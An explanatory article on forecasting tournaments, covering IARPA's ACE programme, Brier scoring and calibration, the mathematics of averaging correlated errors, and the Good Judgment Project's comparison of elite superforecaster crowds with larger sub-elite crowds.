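# Small elite forecaster teams versus large crowds in forecasting tournaments

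## Forecasting tournaments and how they are scored

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The organisers word each question so that its answer will be clear, set a closing date, and apply the same scoring rule to every entrant. The scores can be used to compare individual forecasters and methods of combining their forecasts. The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 as part of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its records are relevant to any organisation that can measure how accurate people are and must decide whether to keep a few proven forecasters or pool the judgements of many.

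### Why IARPA paid for a tournament

Predictions about politics are usually worded too loosely to be tested. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, and that a forecaster who is wrong can always say the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. Loose wording can also mislead people who act on it. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff estimated that an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success. Their report gave the plan "a fair chance", which President Kennedy allegedly took to mean better odds than that. The report's author later said he had expected readers to understand "not too good".

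The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already scored about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts in a 2005 study, and found that the experts had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. But he had to promise them anonymity, and there were no public winners or losers, so the study showed how experts ordinarily forecast and left open how well people could do if they were trying to win.

IARPA had a more immediate concern. Matheny (2010), in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, described intelligence forecasts as typically qualitative and as the work of single analysts or small groups, whose disagreements generally went unquantified. Matheny also told the bidders that research consistently favoured mathematical combinations of many independent forecasts, and that the plain average of a crowd had proved difficult to beat. That average became the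 benchmark. The plan required a team to improve on it by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and 65% in the fourth. (ACE was one of two crowdsourcing efforts that the intelligence agencies sponsored in that decade, as Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) record; the other was an internal market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market.)

### The Good Judgment Project

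Five research teams entered the tournament. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that together they recruited thousands of participants and sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. The winner was the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a team centred on the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley. IARPA (2017) later opened the project's millions of forecasts to other researchers.

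The tournament had four seasons of about nine months each, with 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). New questions appeared in batches throughout each season, and the median question stayed open for 82 days. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed.

GJP recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. It required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first season began with 2,246 volunteers, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Almost two-thirds of the volunteers had some postgraduate training and 83% were men, so even the project's ordinary forecasters were far from representative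 of the public. GJP paid anyone who made enough forecasts $150 for the first season and $250 for each later one, plus $100 for returning. Accuracy did not affect the payment, but accurate forecasters got a place on a leaderboard.

The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, in teams or as traders on a market, and to receive training in probability or none.

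One of the tournament's questions ran twice, with different deadlines. In September 2011 forecasters had to give the probability that Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister of Italy, would leave office before 1 October, by resignation, a lost vote or any other means. He stayed, so the answer was no. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists a second version that opened on 8 November with a deadline of 1 January 2012. Berlusconi lost his parliamentary majority that day, according to the BBC's *Italy crisis*, and resigned on 12 November. The question closed the same day, and the answer was yes.

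### The Brier score

ACE took its measure of accuracy from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between forecast and outcome for each possible answer, squaring the gaps and adding them up:

Brier score = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fᵣ − oᵣ)²

Here r is the number of possible answers, f is the probability the forecaster gave each answer, and o is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the rest. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in an answer that turns out to be wrong.

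Suppose a forecaster gave Berlusconi a 90% chance of leaving and a 10% chance of staying in both versions of the question. The score would be (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 in November, when he left, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 in September, when he stayed. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance on a yes/no question scores 0.5 either way.

Many later studies use a scale from 0 to 1, which counts only the squared gap on "yes". This halves the score for a yes/no question, because the two squared gaps are always equal: a forecaster who is 0.1 too low on "yes" is 0.1 too high on "no". A score of 0.02 therefore becomes 0.01, 1.62 becomes 0.81, and the score for always forecasting 50% becomes 0.25. Scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both use the same scale, and even specialists mix the scales up. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues gives the two-part formula for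 forecasts of 60% and 40% but prints the results as 0.16 and 0.36, which belong to the shorter scale. The formula as written gives 0.32 and 0.72.

ACE scored every question daily because forecasters could revise their forecasts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that the evaluator averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions, so a question open for a week counted as much as one open for months. If a forecaster said 60% for the first half of the time a question was open and 90% for the second half, and the event happened, the daily scores would be 0.32 and then 0.02, and the question score would be 0.17. Forecasters therefore got better (lower) scores for being right early. For its own leaderboards, GJP carried an unrevised forecast over to the next day and gave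 people the average score of their condition on questions they skipped. Without that adjustment for skipped questions, a forecaster could have ranked higher simply by choosing easy questions.

A score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. Another question from the first season concerned a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. As the weeks passed without incident, many of the best forecasters sensibly lowered their estimates. Then the captain of a Chinese fishing boat stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the answer became yes. A forecaster who had lowered their estimate to 4% would have scored 1.84 for that day. Only an average over many questions can distinguish such bad luck from bad judgement.

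### Why the score rewards honest probabilities

Brier complained that older scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by stating forecasts they didn't believe. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief.

A simpler rule that scores the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome fails this test because it encourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is a better score because lower is better here.

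Squaring the gap removes the temptation. Let p be what the forecaster believes and q what they report. On the 0-to-1 scale the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot control the last term. The term before it reaches its minimum, zero, when q equals p. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. On the 0-to-2 scale, both scores double.

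In an example from GJP's training material, raising a forecast from 90% to 99% improves the ACE score by about 0.02 if the event happens. If it does not, the score worsens by 0.34 under the formula (the training text says about 0.38). Raising the forecast therefore improves the expected score only if the forecaster is more than 94.5% sure the event will happen.

Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly, but GJP's forecasters were also competing for places on a leaderboard, which can weaken that incentive. Someone who cares only about finishing first may do better by gambling on extreme forecasts, although the gamble is less likely to succeed over a longer run of questions. The choice among proper rules seems to matter less. Mellers and colleagues repeated their main analyses with two other proper rules, one harsher than the Brier score on confident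 errors and one more lenient, and the findings held.

### Uncertainty, calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score mixes together several things that it is useful to separate. The standard method sorts forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability and then compares each group with what happened:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the base rate, which is how often the events happen overall. It depends on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the frequencies with which the events in each group occurred. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies are from the base rate, and so how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is subtracted because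 more discrimination lowers the score.

Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes/no questions. The forecaster gives five events a 90% chance, and four of them happen. The forecaster gives the other five a 10% chance, and one happens. The eight forecasts that favored the actual outcome score 0.02 each and the other two score 1.62 each, for an average of 0.34.

For yes/no questions on the 0-to-2 scale, uncertainty is twice the base rate times its complement, or 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. In both groups, the stated probability is 0.1 away from the observed frequency (90% against 80%, and 10% against 20%), so the calibration error is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The observed frequency is 0.3 away from the base rate in both groups, so discrimination is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Adding uncertainty and calibration error, then subtracting discrimination, gives the same figure as before, 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.18 = 0.34.

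| Forecasts on the ten questions | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 10% on five | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 80% on five, 20% on five | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 50% on all ten | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The forecaster in the last row is perfectly calibrated but has no knowledge of which events will happen. The forecaster in the second row has the same knowledge as the one in the first and has only made the forecasts less extreme. This correction needs no new information, and a formula can often make it afterwards. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because a forecaster can't learn from rescaling which events need higher probabilities and which need lower ones.

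Raw scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because some sets are more uncertain than others. In Brier's own illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster could have scored 0.42 without any skill by saying 30% every time, while the ten actual forecasts scored 0.19. A base rate also means little for ACE's questions, which mixed elections, oil prices and wars, and the order of their answers is arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by averaging the calculation over the different ways of ordering the answers.

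### Prediction polls and prediction markets

In a prediction poll, forecasters state their probabilities directly and receive individual scores, and a formula combines their forecasts into one, called the aggregate. If one person says 40% and another 10%, the simplest formula, an unweighted average, gives 25%. GJP ran some polls in which people worked alone and others in which they worked in teams. Team members could share information and debate a question, but each entered a separate forecast, and the team did not have to agree.

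In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. GJP's contracts paid $100 in play money if the event happened and nothing if it didn't, so a price of $30 corresponds to a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Each trader started a season with $10,000, and the leaderboard ranked traders by how much they had at the end.

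One of the project's two designs was a continuous double auction (CDA), in which traders deal with each other. A trader who offers to buy at $35, for example, needs another who is willing to sell at that price. When a question attracts little interest, there may be nobody to trade with, and the price can stay the same even though someone has learned something new.

The second design replaces the missing partner with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and will always trade. GJP's version used the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson devised for markets with few traders. If Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, then

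price of "yes" = $100 × e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The number b sets how strongly the price reacts to a purchase. GJP fixed it at 250. In a new market, where both sides start at $50.00, buying 100 "yes" shares moves the "yes" price to $59.87. With b at 1,000, the same purchase would move it only to $52.50. A single trader, well informed or not, can shift an LMSR price without waiting for another trader to take the other side.

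### Elite and sub-elite crowds

At the end of each season, GJP invited the top 2% of forecasters in each condition to join an elite group, called superforecasters, for the next season. Poll forecasters qualified by their Brier scores and market traders by their earnings. The first group, formed after the 2011–12 season, had 60 people in five teams of twelve.

An elite crowd includes only people with a record of high accuracy. The sub-elite crowd is everyone else, which means the remaining 98% and newcomers who have no record yet. Some of these newcomers may be as good as anyone in the elite but have not had time to show it.

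To find its elite forecasters, GJP needed thousands of people to forecast dozens of questions, then had to wait most of a year for the outcomes. The smaller group also offered less protection than a large crowd against any one member's mistakes. A large crowd can start forecasting immediately, but its aggregate includes forecasts from many people who know less.

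## Why a few accurate judges can beat many average ones

Averaging improves forecasts because people's errors partly cancel. If one forecaster is 20 points too high and another is 20 points too low, their average is right. But if both are 20 points too high, so is the average, and adding a thousand people who make the same mistake would not help. Whether a large crowd can make up for its members' lower accuracy therefore depends on how similar their errors are.

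### How errors combine

A judge's error here is the gap between the probability they give and the best probability anyone could have given on the available evidence. Suppose n judges are equally accurate and none leans consistently high or low. Let v be the average squared error of one judge (the error variance), and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

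The error of the average is the sum of all the errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n² products. In n of them, a judge's error is multiplied by itself, which gives v on average. The other n(n − 1) pair the errors of two different judges, which gives rv on average (the covariance). So

expected squared error = [nv + n(n − 1)rv] ÷ n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the crowd grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but rv stays. No number of extra judges can remove it.

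Judges may also share a bias, b, that pushes all their forecasts in the same direction on every question. Averaging does not reduce this bias, so the expected squared error becomes b² + v(r + (1 − r)/n). One cause is shared information. If all the judges have read the same report, each builds it into their estimate, and the average counts it many times over. Rilling (2024) points out in *Neutral Pivoting* that this can bias the average of even a large and skilled crowd.

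In a hypothetical example, a crowd of 400 ordinary judges has v = 0.04 (a typical error of 20 percentage points) and r = 0.5. Twelve elite judges have v = 0.02 (about 14 points) and r = 0.6. The elite judges' errors are more alike, perhaps because they follow the same sources and reason in similar ways.

| Judges averaged | Ordinary, r = 0.5 | Elite, r = 0.6 | Ordinary, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
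| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0136 | 0.0080 |
| 12 | 0.0217 | 0.0127 | 0.0033 |
| 400 | 0.0201 | 0.0120 | 0.0001 |

The twelve elite judges have an expected squared error of about 0.013, against 0.020 for the crowd of 400. A single elite judge would do as well as the whole crowd. But if the ordinary judges' errors were unrelated, the crowd's error would fall to 0.0001, far below the elite group's. The two groups do equally well when the correlation between the ordinary judges' errors is about 0.31. A shared bias of 12 points would also add 0.0144 to the crowd's error, so even 400 otherwise independent judges would do worse than an unbiased elite group.

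Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few judges. Averaging n judges instead of using one reduces the expected squared error by v(1 − r)(1 − 1/n). Five judges therefore achieve 80% of the maximum reduction and ten achieve 90%, whatever the values of v and r.

In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) examined how group size affects accuracy in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey that now has about 40 participants. They drew random groups of up to 20 economists from the surveys of 1968 to 2023 and averaged each group's forecasts, repeating the draw 30,000 times for each group size. Groups of five to ten achieved most of the gains from averaging. The squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation, which correspond to correlations between forecasters'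 errors of roughly 0.8 and 0.6. These correlations are high partly because errors are measured against actual outcomes, so all forecasters share the error caused by a shock that nobody could have foreseen.

Real economists differ in accuracy, and some pairs think more alike than others. Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still describes the average performance of randomly chosen groups, as long as v and rv are averages over the whole panel. A group chosen for its accuracy has its own v and r, so it needs a separate calculation.

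### Two views of what makes a crowd wise

In one tradition, a good crowd is large and diverse, and its members judge independently. The journalist James Surowiecki popularized this view in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). The standard example comes from the statistician Francis Galton, who collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair in 1906. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

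Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that diversity can matter more than ability. The University of Michigan's *Random groups solve problems better than select groups* describes their computer models, in which groups of randomly chosen problem solvers did better on average than groups of the best individuals because the random groups searched for solutions in more varied ways. Averaging forecasts is a different task. A searcher who is stuck can benefit from one good idea from a weak colleague, whereas an average also includes the colleague's bad ones.

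*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements has a lower expected squared error than the judgement of one member picked at random, even if the more skilled are more likely to be picked. By this definition almost any crowd is wise. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports betting experiment whose participants had a systematic bias, and found that the crowd was not especially accurate but still did better than its members. They also found that averaging nearly always beats relying on the best member, unless it is certain who that is.

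Researchers concluded that the ideal members of a group are people whose errors are negatively correlated, so that one person's estimate tends to be too high when another's is too low. This is hard to arrange in a large group. Two people can make exactly opposite errors, but a third cannot be the opposite of both. If every pair among 400 judges has the same correlation, it can be no lower than about −0.0025, which is practically zero.

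The other tradition starts from individual accuracy. Its strong form, which Atanasov and colleagues summarise as "getting the right people on the bus", is to find the best forecasters, keep them and average their forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) observe in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that crowd research since Galton has mostly looked for better ways to collect and combine estimates, and has taken forecasters' skill as given. They suggest that skill may matter more than how estimates are collected or combined.

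The two sides partly measure different things. Davis-Stober and colleagues ask how much better a crowd is than its own members, and define the optimally wise crowd as the one with the largest gap. In the example above, averaging lowers the error of the 400 ordinary judges by 0.020 and that of the twelve elite judges by only 0.007. The ordinary crowd is therefore "wiser" in this sense, but its forecasts are still worse, and an organisation that needs a forecast cares about the final error.

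Group size also affects how much diversity matters. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) modelled several types of forecasters, with similar errors within each type. They found that the most accurate type should form the majority of a small group, while a large group should consist mainly of the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance. Individual errors matter in a small group, but in a very large one they average out, leaving only the covariance, rv, in the formula. Accurate people can have the advantage in large groups too. The elite judges in the example have the higher correlation but the lower covariance, 0.012 against 0.020, because their errors are smaller. Selecting for accuracy fails in a large group only if it makes people's errors so similar that the covariance rises.

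### Tests of select crowds

Choosing the best judges is harder in practice than in the example, because past results depend partly on luck. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. In the next six months his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick used this case in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an early draft of *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), to introduce a compromise in which judges are ranked by past accuracy and the estimates of the top few are averaged. They tested the method on 40 sets of laboratory data, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 economic forecasts from the survey that Diebold and colleagues later used. They ranked judges either on the latest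 round alone or on all earlier rounds. In the table, 1.00 is the error of the average judge and lower is better. The rows for top judges average the results for groups of two to ten.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best judge, latest round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge, all earlier rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Top judges, latest round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
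| Top judges, all earlier rounds | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Small groups of top judges clearly beat the single best judge in every comparison. Their advantage over the average of everyone was much smaller, and only the result for economic forecasts (0.74) was statistically distinguishable from that average. Group size also mattered. In the laboratory data, the top seven judges, chosen on the longer record, beat the full crowd, but no group chosen on the latest round alone did.

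A further experiment showed how easily people choose too few judges. Mannes and colleagues asked 80 students to predict US interest rates over 24 periods by relying on a panel of 11 economists, and let half of the students average any subset they liked. Those students most often chose two economists. Always averaging the two who had done best in the previous period would have given an average error of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for the top three, 0.46 for the top six and 0.48 for the whole panel. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 economists every time.

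The 2014 article covered 90 data sets and concluded that averaging five knowledgeable judges works well in a wide range of settings. Tisdall (2026), in the university lecture slides *Consensus*, uses the article's simulations of a crowd of 50 to explain when selecting a few judges helps. This depends partly on how much the judges differ in skill and partly on bracketing, which is how often two judges fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 600, guesses of 400 and 800 bracket it, and their average is exactly right. Guesses of 700 and 900 do not bracket it, and their average is 200 too high, the same as their average error.

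Averaging everyone is safer when skill varies little and bracketing is common, because selection then hardly lowers v, and dropping people removes errors that would have offset others. It is also safer when the track record is too short to show who is good. With no record at all, picking five judges is the same as picking five at random. Even then, the loss can still be small if errors are strongly correlated. For the ordinary judges with r = 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.024 with five and 0.020 with 400. If errors were independent, cutting the crowd from 400 to five would make its expected squared error 80 times as large.

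In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Soll says that the method is meant for cases with perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tried selection on a far larger scale, using an online fantasy soccer game in which about 2.5 million people managed imaginary teams of real English Premier League players. Each week a manager names one player as captain, whose points count double. The researchers treated this choice as a vote for the player likely to do best, and took the most popular captain in a group as the group's choice.

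From a random sample of 100,000 managers, they kept the 61,635 who had played in earlier seasons. They ranked these managers with a simple statistical model based on how long they had played and how well they had done, then added up the points that each group's captains earned in the 38 weeks of the 2012–13 season. Copying a randomly chosen manager's captains earned 212 points on average. Choosing captains by a vote of all 61,635 earned about 280, and a random group of 30 or so did nearly as well. Every group of the highest-ranked managers, from one person up to 10,000, earned more than 300, although 93% of the top 10,000 individually failed to reach 300.

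These results are strong evidence that past records can identify a better crowd in advance, but weaker evidence for very small teams. A group of 10,000 is a sixth of the sample, and the results for small groups fluctuated as each new manager joined. All the groups also faced the same 38 weeks, so a few lucky choices of captain could have helped many of them at once. Managers could choose a captain only from their own 15 players, so the votes were not pure forecasts.

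Goldstein and colleagues also built a model that isolates a different disadvantage of large crowds. Judges choose between two options, and their errors are independent. The best judge is right 80% of the time, the 60th 59% and the 100th 54.5%, with accuracy continuing to fall toward 50% as more judges are added. The majority vote is most accurate with 61 judges. Later judges are still better than chance, but they add more noise than information, and eventually the majority does worse than the best judge alone. As a rule of thumb, a new judge helps if their margin over chance is at least half the group's average. If the group's members are right 70% of the time on average, a new judge must be right at least 60% of the time to help. The harm comes partly from counting all votes equally, since weak judges would do less damage if their votes counted for less.

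### What a judge adds to a crowd

The rule of thumb assumes independent errors. When errors are correlated, a judge's own accuracy can be a poor guide to whether they will improve the crowd. Let m be the expected squared error of an existing average of n people, v′ that of a new judge, and c the covariance between the new judge's error and the crowd's. Adding the judge with equal weight improves the average if

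v′ + 2nc < (2n + 1)m

When n is large, v′ hardly matters, and the condition is roughly that c is less than m. For the crowd of 400, m is about 0.020. A poor forecaster with a typical error of 30 points (v′ = 0.09) would improve the crowd's forecast slightly if c were 0.010. A much better forecaster, with a typical error of 16 points (v′ = 0.025), would make it slightly worse if c were 0.021, because they would mostly repeat the crowd's existing mistakes.

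Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, turned this idea into a measure of each judge's contribution. They score the crowd on each question with and without the judge's forecast, then average the difference over all the questions the judge answered. Their scores are Brier scores rescaled so that higher is better. A perfect forecast scores 100, always saying 50% on yes/no questions scores 75, and the worst possible forecast scores 0.

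Suppose three judges give an event a 20% chance, a fourth gives it 60%, and it happens. The crowd's average is 30%, which scores 51. Without the fourth judge, the average would be 20%, which scores 36, so the fourth judge contributes 15 points. Each of the others contributes about −5. If all four say 90% on the next question and the event happens, they all get excellent scores but contribute nothing. A judge contributes a lot by being right when most of the crowd is wrong.

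Budescu and Chen tested the measure on 104 yes/no questions from Forecasting ACE, a public website where volunteers could forecast as many events as they liked. They limited the analysis to the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, and predicted each event using weights calculated from all the other events.

| How the forecasts were combined | Average score (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score, 0 to 2 |
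|---|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 | 0.23 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.46 | 0.27 |
| All 420 judges, equal weights | 83.73 | 0.33 |
| 220 most accurate judges, weighted by accuracy | 80.07 | 0.40 |
| All 420 judges, weighted by accuracy | 77.35 | 0.45 |

Weighting judges by their contribution closed 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. About 60% of that gain came from leaving some judges out, and the rest came from the weights. The method also beat the plain average on 71 of 90 new events, with weights updated as each outcome became known.

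The poor results for accuracy weights are surprising and do not hold everywhere, since weighting by past accuracy improved GJP's forecasts. The website's results may differ partly because its users chose their own questions, and choosing easy ones could inflate their raw scores. Contribution scores avoid much of this problem because they compare the crowd with and without the judge on the same question.

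Budescu and Chen then applied their measure to professional forecasts of European inflation from 1999 to 2011, where on average about 36 people made positive contributions. A plain average of the top six did best, scoring 62.57 against 57.86 for the average of everyone. Using fewer than three people did worse than averaging everyone. Six was the best number only in hindsight, so the exact number is a less reliable guide than the general pattern. For economic growth, neither the full panel nor the weighted contributors did better than assigning equal probabilities to every possible range, so the panel had no expertise for selection to find.

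Ranking the inflation forecasters by accuracy would also have missed some who helped the crowd. Of the 76 economists with at least ten forecasts, 20 were both accurate and helpful to the crowd. Another 15 improved the crowd's forecasts on average, even though their own scored worse than assigning equal probabilities to every outcome would have. Their contributions rose and fell over the years, which Budescu and Chen attribute to their relying on signals that were useful only at certain times.

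## The direct test of elite and ordinary crowds

In most tests of select crowds, researchers take answers that people have already given and count only those of the best performers. The Good Judgment Project instead moved its most accurate forecasters into their own groups, where they worked for whole seasons while everyone else answered the same questions. Atanasov and colleagues compared the two kinds of crowd in the tournament's fourth and last season. Earlier publications had covered superforecasters only as individuals working in team polls, so they could not show whether the superforecasters' performance was due to the people or the teams.

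### Four crowds and 136 questions

By Season 4 the project had enough elite forecasters for two crowds, with 139 in team polls, split into ten teams of 12 to 16, and 122 in an LMSR market, where each traded alone. The sub-elite crowds were more than three times as large, with 430 people in team polls and 404 in a separate LMSR market. (One table in the paper swaps these last two numbers.) All four crowds faced the same 136 questions on geopolitics, economics and public health.

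The market's forecast for each day was its last price as of midnight. For the polls, a formula combined the more recent individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then extremized the result (moved it away from 50%). The researchers tuned the formula for each crowd using only data from earlier seasons. For the sub-elite polls, it kept the newest 20% of forecasts and gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. For the elite polls, it kept the newest 73% and gave the most accurate forecaster about 13 times the median weight.

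| System | Sub-elite Brier score | Elite Brier score | Elite improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |
| LMSR markets | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |

These scores are on the 0-to-2 scale and give partial credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers, such as price ranges. Across both systems, the elite crowds scored 0.045 lower, an improvement of 21%. That gap is more than four times its standard error of 0.010, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A forecaster who gave the right answer to every yes/no question a 68% chance would score about the same as the sub-elite polls, and one who gave it 72% would match the elite polls. Each crowd's score varied far more between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a test with only ten questions could easily have shown the opposite result.

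The choice between polls and markets mattered less. Polls scored 0.015 better, which Atanasov and colleagues call a statistical tie, and the elite advantage was about the same size in both systems. The tie does not prove that the systems are equally good. With a standard error of 0.010, the data are compatible with anything from a tiny lead for markets to a lead of about 0.035 for polls, which would be equal to most of the elite crowds' advantage.

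The researchers repeated the comparison with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score. The elite crowds still did better, by 18% in polls and 14% in markets.

### What the elite crowds did better

Splitting the Brier score into its parts shows that the elite crowds were better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The scores below give no partial credit for near misses, so they are a little higher. The uncertainty component was 0.61 for all four crowds.

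| Crowd | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite polls | 0.009 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Sub-elite polls | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Elite market | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Sub-elite market | 0.011 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The elite and sub-elite polls had practically identical calibration, and the difference of 0.07 in discrimination accounts for the whole gap between their scores. The elite market was the worst calibrated of the four. Its prices were too cautious, and extremizing them afterwards brought its score close to that of the elite polls. There was no equally easy way to correct the sub-elite crowds' weaker discrimination.

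The calibration figures for polls describe the combined forecasts after the formula had extremized them, so they don't show that individual ordinary forecasters were as well calibrated as individual superforecasters.

A better formula could not make up for weaker forecasters either. The table compares the full formula with a simple average of everyone's latest forecast, again with partial credit for near misses.

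| Team polls | Simple average | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-elite | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Elite | 0.166 | 0.156 |

The formula improved the sub-elite score by 11% and the elite score by 6%, probably because the elite crowd had fewer outdated forecasts and fewer weak forecasters to discount. Replacing the sub-elite crowd with the elite one improved the score by 27% with the simple average and by 23% with the formula. The simple average of elite forecasts also beat the sub-elite forecast from the fully tuned formula. Atanasov and colleagues report that lead as 15%, but their published scores, 0.166 and 0.203, imply 18%.

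The researchers then tested how many elite forecasters were necessary. They could do this only for polls, because traders react to each other's prices, so nobody can know what a market would have done with fewer traders. The teams had a reason not to share information with their rivals, so leaving some teams out should not have changed the others' forecasts. For each number of teams from two to nine, the researchers drew ten random combinations and took the simple average of their members' forecasts.

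All ten teams together scored 0.166. Pairs of teams, with 24 to 28 people per pair, averaged 0.176, only 6% worse. All ten pairs the researchers drew would have beaten the sub-elite crowd, even with the full formula applied to the sub-elite forecasts.

The simulation did not go below two teams, but the formula for averaging correlated errors gives a rough estimate for one. Fitted to the scores for two and ten teams, it gives a score of about 0.19 for a single team and a best possible score of about 0.16 for any number of such teams. By this estimate, a typical team of about 14 people would still have beaten the tuned sub-elite crowd's 0.203, but by a much smaller margin, and a below-average team might not have.

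The sub-elite crowd's greater size could do little to close the gap, because most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first ten or so people, and both crowds were much larger than that.

### How far the design supports these claims

The project randomly assigned sub-elite forecasters to polls or markets, but let the 107 superforecasters who had been active in Season 3 choose, and 85 of them stayed in team polls. Among the newly promoted superforecasters, 45 of the 47 from team polls joined the elite polls, and all 82 from the markets joined the elite market. As a result, 61% of the elite poll forecasters had already spent a season in the elite, compared with 18% of the elite traders. Returning superforecasters had been more accurate than newly promoted ones in Season 3, so the elite polls may have had stronger forecasters than the elite market.

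The lack of random assignment weakens the comparison between elite polls and elite markets. With random assignment, the market might have done somewhat better, though Atanasov and colleagues calculate that relative scores would have had to shift by 25% for the market to have a significant lead. The comparison between elite and sub-elite crowds is much more reliable. Both elite crowds beat both sub-elite crowds, so moving some superforecasters from one system to the other would be unlikely to reverse the result.

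It is less clear how much of the 21% came from selection itself. Superforecasters worked alongside other superforecasters and had practised for at least one season, and the project invited them to workshops with travel expenses paid. Teamwork cannot account for the whole advantage, because elite traders in the markets did not work in teams and still beat the sub-elite market by 20%. Experience, workshops and the motivation that comes with elite status may also have contributed, so the 21% is best read as the combined effect of selection and all these advantages.

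Effort was part of what set the elite forecasters apart. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made more than five forecasts on each. Daily scoring favoured people who updated their forecasts as news came in over equally skilled people who forecast only once. But outdated forecasts can't fully explain the elite's lead in the polls, because the formula discarded the oldest 80% of sub-elite forecasts and the elite still won comfortably.

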